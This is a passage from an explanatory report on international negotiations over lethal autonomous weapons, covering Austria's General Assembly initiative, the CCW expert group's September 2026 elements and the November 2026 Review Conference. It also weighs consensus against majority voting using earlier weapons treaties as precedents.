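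In the security session, Austria called the spread of these weapons to armed groups and criminals one of the "most under-explored aspects" of the subject. It asked whether export controls could prevent this or whether states would have to impose limits while companies are still developing the weapons. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime also briefed the session. Rules on how armies may use a weapon do little to stop a militia from assembling one from parts, so a treaty would need separate provisions on the spread of these weapons to such groups.

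None of these subjects was entirely new. The Human Rights Council had already taken up the human rights questions, and Austria had argued about ethics in Geneva for years. In den Bosch said that his group had a narrow mandate and few meeting days, and that outside meetings covered topics it could not discuss in detail.

At least two dozen countries that had not joined the CCW attended, a little over a third of all UN members outside it. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) shows that Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Nigeria and Kiribati spoke, Kiribati in three sessions. Egypt said that technology had far outpaced diplomacy and asked whether the expert group was chasing a moving target with an outdated mandate.

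### The objection about duplication

Acheson reports that Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States objected to any "parallel" work on the subject. Australia made a fuller case on behalf of 21 states, including Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. It said that a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". The joint statement, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Australian Mission to the United Nations, 2025), argued that Geneva has the legal, military and technical expertise and offers the best chance of an outcome every state could accept. It added that states outside the CCW can attend as observers.

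Austria repeated the resolution's assurance that the consultations complemented the Geneva work, and called them a bridge between Geneva and the General Assembly. According to Acheson, most participants agreed. The 21 states quoted the same passage of the resolution, holding Austria to that assurance.

The charge that the two-day meeting duplicated the expert group's work is weak, because delegates spent much of their time on matters the group had barely touched. The objectors were probably more worried about what would come next. Amnesty International used the meeting to urge the General Assembly to open treaty negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states* called for another round in New York. The Assembly did not arrange either of these that autumn.

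### Did the meetings change anyone's mind?

In September 2025, four months after the New York meeting, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the expert group's draft. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined them by 12 November, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). In August 2026 the campaign counted more than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, a majority of the convention's members, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The total reached 76 in September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

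These figures cannot show what the meetings achieved, because the series begins after both. Delegates met in Vienna before in den Bosch first proposed the draft that August. The rise from 42 to 76 also has other plausible causes. He revised the draft after each session to meet governments' concerns, the group's mandate was due to end in 2026, and campaigners were lobbying for signatures while reports of autonomous weapons in Ukraine multiplied.

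The list of the 42 states in Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (2025) gives a further reason for doubt. Nine of them, including France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, had joined Australia's statement in May, telling the New York meeting that the work belonged in Geneva. Their support for the Geneva text in September was consistent with that position. The prospect of a rival process may have made them keener for the expert group to succeed, but that is a guess about their motives.

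There is a slightly better hint of influence in the case of Trinidad and Tobago, which hosted the Caribbean conference in 2023 and by May 2025 was one of the two newest members of the CCW. If the conference contributed to its joining, the campaign outside Geneva helped expand the membership of the CCW, which meets in Geneva.

The meetings had less effect on the draft itself. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States insisted in September 2026 on changes that dropped the draft's reference to ethical considerations and narrowed its scope from international law as a whole to humanitarian law. These changes removed much of what delegates had discussed in New York. A month earlier, Stop Killer Robots had noted that the expert group had still not addressed weapons that target people, the issue Austria had singled out in Vienna.

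## Is a treaty better pursued by consensus or by majority vote?

A majority vote would probably produce a stricter treaty sooner, but without the United States or Russia. Consensus keeps both countries in the talks, and in September 2026 they accepted a common description of autonomous weapons. Two months later, the same rule let them stop the CCW's Review Conference from opening treaty negotiations. The choice depends largely on whether a treaty can restrain governments that refuse to join it, and earlier weapons treaties have a mixed record on this.

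### Two meanings of "inclusive"

Defenders of the CCW call it the more inclusive forum because the main military powers belong to it, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They say these states take part because nobody can outvote them. Defenders of the General Assembly consider it more inclusive because every UN member has a seat there, although the majority can outvote the states whose weapons matter most.

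In December 2025 the Assembly adopted Austria's resolution by 164 votes to 6. Under consensus, one objection would have stopped it. But the six opponents included Russia and the United States, and because every state has one vote, the size of the majority is a poor guide to how many of the world's autonomous weapons a treaty would cover.

The CCW doesn't include every important producer either. Iran, whose attack drones Russia has used in Ukraine, has never joined.

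### The case for the CCW

Singapore made the main argument in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference. Its delegate acknowledged that many consider a binding treaty the gold standard, but said that a treaty without the states most capable of building and using autonomous weapons would hardly be effective. The remarks are in a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

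Even a protocol agreed in Geneva would bind the United States and Russia only if they joined it. Consensus makes them more likely to join, because governments are more willing to accept rules they helped to write. The United States has joined all five CCW protocols but neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty.

The CCW also brings together military, legal and technical experts, which helps with definitions. For example, an army might send the tank-hunting drone after any tank in an area, or after one column that its officers had already identified. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript of the expert group's last day in September 2026, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the first use falls within the group's description of an autonomous weapon because the system itself picks targets from a category. The second apparently does not, because people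 chose the group of targets. General Assembly debates are seldom this precise, but governments could send the same experts to another conference.

Defenders of the CCW also worry about scattering the work across several forums. India warned in September against parallel mandates and sets of rules. South Africa's warning carries more weight because the country wants treaty negotiations but still opposed moving them out of the convention.

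South Korea also warned against fragmentation, but in 2025 it had joined the Netherlands in sponsoring a separate General Assembly resolution on military AI. The draft provided for three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026, at an estimated cost of $78,000, according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The resolution covers every military use of AI, so it doesn't strictly compete with the CCW talks, but small delegations have to follow both.

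### The case for another forum

Under consensus, any one government can block a sentence in a draft. Delegates know this, so they have reason to propose less than they want.

The CCW's defenders can answer that the veto sometimes protects a treaty's supporters. In 2011 the United States, Russia and others backed a CCW protocol on cluster munitions that was much weaker than the treaty other states had already made. About fifty governments, including Austria, opposed the protocol and it failed, but they might have lost a majority vote.

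Negotiations moved out of the CCW could still run by consensus. The General Assembly can set up a body that works that way, as it has done on cybersecurity. The advantage over the CCW is that a majority in the Assembly can still act if consensus fails.

The other complaint is that a third of UN members are not parties to the CCW, though they can join or attend as observers. Observer access looked less secure in November 2026, when, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening day of the Review Conference.

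### Is Austria forum-shopping?

Forum-shopping means taking an issue to the institution whose rules or membership favour the result one wants. Austria did some of this when it went to the General Assembly partly for its membership, as Kmentt has said openly.

Austria asked the Assembly to support the expert group in Geneva and urge it to finish its text, rather than using its majority in New York to replace the talks. It joined the consensus on that text in September 2026, although its delegate called the result "quite below our expectations". If Austria had wanted an excuse to leave, it could have let the talks fail. The following month it helped propose a new protocol inside the CCW.

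Austria seems so far to have used the Assembly mainly to put pressure on the CCW. Its conduct would also fit a plan to show that it has tried everything in Geneva before it leaves, though there is no sign yet of such a plan.

A government that wants no new rules has good reason to prefer a body where it has a veto. Russia helped bring about a General Assembly working group on cybersecurity, as Cuba's delegate recalled in the First Committee in 2025, so it does not object in principle to taking security questions to the Assembly.

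### What earlier treaties suggest

The landmine treaty is the precedent campaigners cite most. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to conclude a ban, Austria wrote the first draft, and states adopted the treaty in Oslo in September 1997. The United States wanted exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. Russia, China and India also stayed out.

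About 160 states belong to the Mine Ban Treaty, and its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty seems to have affected some states that haven't joined, too. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991, although that restraint began before the treaty existed. But in 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, and Russia, which is also not a member, has mined large parts of Ukraine since 2022.

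The cluster munitions treaty has a similar history. After the CCW failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, Norway started a separate process, and states adopted a ban in Dublin in 2008. More than 110 have joined, including Britain, France and Germany. The last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making the weapons in 2016, although the United States had not joined. But Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war, and some of Ukraine's came from American stocks.

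Both treaties clearly changed what their members did, and they probably made the weapons harder to sell or justify in other countries. That may be why Russia and the United States resist a treaty on autonomous weapons that they could decline to join. In a major war, though, this stigma did little to restrain governments outside the treaties.

Some states have also left the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons could well face the same problem, because many armies consider these weapons more useful than mines, and a government that fears its neighbour is unlikely to give them up while that neighbour keeps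 them.

However, the withdrawals are not an argument for consensus, because states can also leave the CCW and its protocols with a year's notice. Russia accepted the CCW's weaker rules on mines in 2005 but still laid mines across Ukraine.

The Arms Trade Treaty combined the two methods. States negotiated it by consensus under a General Assembly mandate until March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia also abstained and has not joined, while the United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it. Negotiating by consensus and then voting is probably the most attractive model for Austria, because the large exporters helped write the text before the vote. But the three states that blocked the Arms Trade Treaty were fairly isolated,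 whereas those resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons include the United States and Russia.

The 2017 nuclear ban treaty is the least encouraging precedent. More than 70 states have joined, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has. Its supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time, but no government has yet given up a warhead because of it.

A treaty on autonomous weapons made outside the CCW would therefore depend heavily on whether France, Germany and other European arms producers joined. It might work somewhat like the cluster munitions ban if they did, but would look more like the nuclear weapons ban if they stayed out.

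### The agreement of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains the "set of elements" that the group's mandate called for, but their legal form is still open. The elements describe the weapons and confirm that humanitarian law applies to them. They also call for control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law, list measures to reduce risks, and keep people accountable for what the weapons do.

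Many delegations regretted the group's cuts to earlier drafts, which had said that the weapons should be reliable and predictable and that people should be able to trace how they had behaved. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that humans authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets, such as a drone switching from tanks to lorries. The ICRC regretted the removal of a ban on unpredictable weapons and said the ban had broad support.

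Austria blamed last-minute changes on "a few delegations", which it did not name. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) says, as Human Rights Watch does, that American and Russian representatives pushed to weaken the text. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group, but he also quotes a person familiar with the talks who told the Washington Post that the process was "death by a thousand paper cuts".

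The states that accepted the elements disagreed about their meaning. France said the elements confirmed the two-tier approach, while Cuba complained that the text did not reflect it. Türkiye joined the consensus but stated for the record that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Agreeing on a description was still an achievement, since definitions had divided the group for years.

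### What governments wanted next

At the preparatory meeting that month, Russia called the CCW the best possible platform and said discussion elsewhere was counterproductive. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to keep its weapons under human control. Russia therefore supported the forum but did not want to use it to make a treaty.

The United States was more open to detailed work. It suggested a multi-year mandate with more meetings each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Both a treaty and a voluntary code would need much of this preparation. Britain also wanted the work to continue in the CCW under a mandate with broad support, and did not call for treaty negotiations.

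France said it could support a negotiating mandate but would work towards an outcome everyone could accept. Germany spoke of a "meaningful instrument" without saying whether it should be binding. Peru, whose ambassador was to chair the Review Conference's committee on the subject, wanted a mandate ambitious enough to make progress and balanced enough to win broad support. Peru treated the remaining disagreements as a reason to keep talking.

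Austria said that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. In October it joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in formally proposing an expert group, open to all CCW parties, to negotiate a protocol. Løvold reports that the group would meet for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft to the CCW's annual meeting that year. The negotiators would decide the prohibitions and limits, building on the September elements.

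On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not join, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). France and Germany took a firmer position than they had in September, which left Britain further from its large European allies.

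### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Its objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that by Friday evening the talks had overrun and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

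The talks ended after four on Saturday morning, with the parties agreeing to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. They left open whether it would be binding. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". In *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said only that some countries had objected to the word. He expected the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate.

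In 2021 the parties had told the group to elaborate "possible measures", and now they told it to elaborate an instrument. This was progress for the CCW, but not much for five years' work. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry welcoming a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument". One diplomat at the talks was more cautious, telling Reuters that the military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol "remains a possibility", as The Jerusalem Post reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

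If the conference had decided by majority vote, the seven states' proposal would probably have passed, and the parties could have had a draft protocol by the end of 2027. The consensus decision keeps Russia and the United States involved for two more years, but it lets either of them block the result.

Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, called the outcome disappointing and said it did not reflect the urgency of the problem. She said Austria had fought for a stronger negotiating position and would keep working to regulate AI weapons, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* (2026). Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. France and Germany had wanted a negotiating mandate in Geneva and failed to get one, but neither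 had yet said it would negotiate elsewhere.
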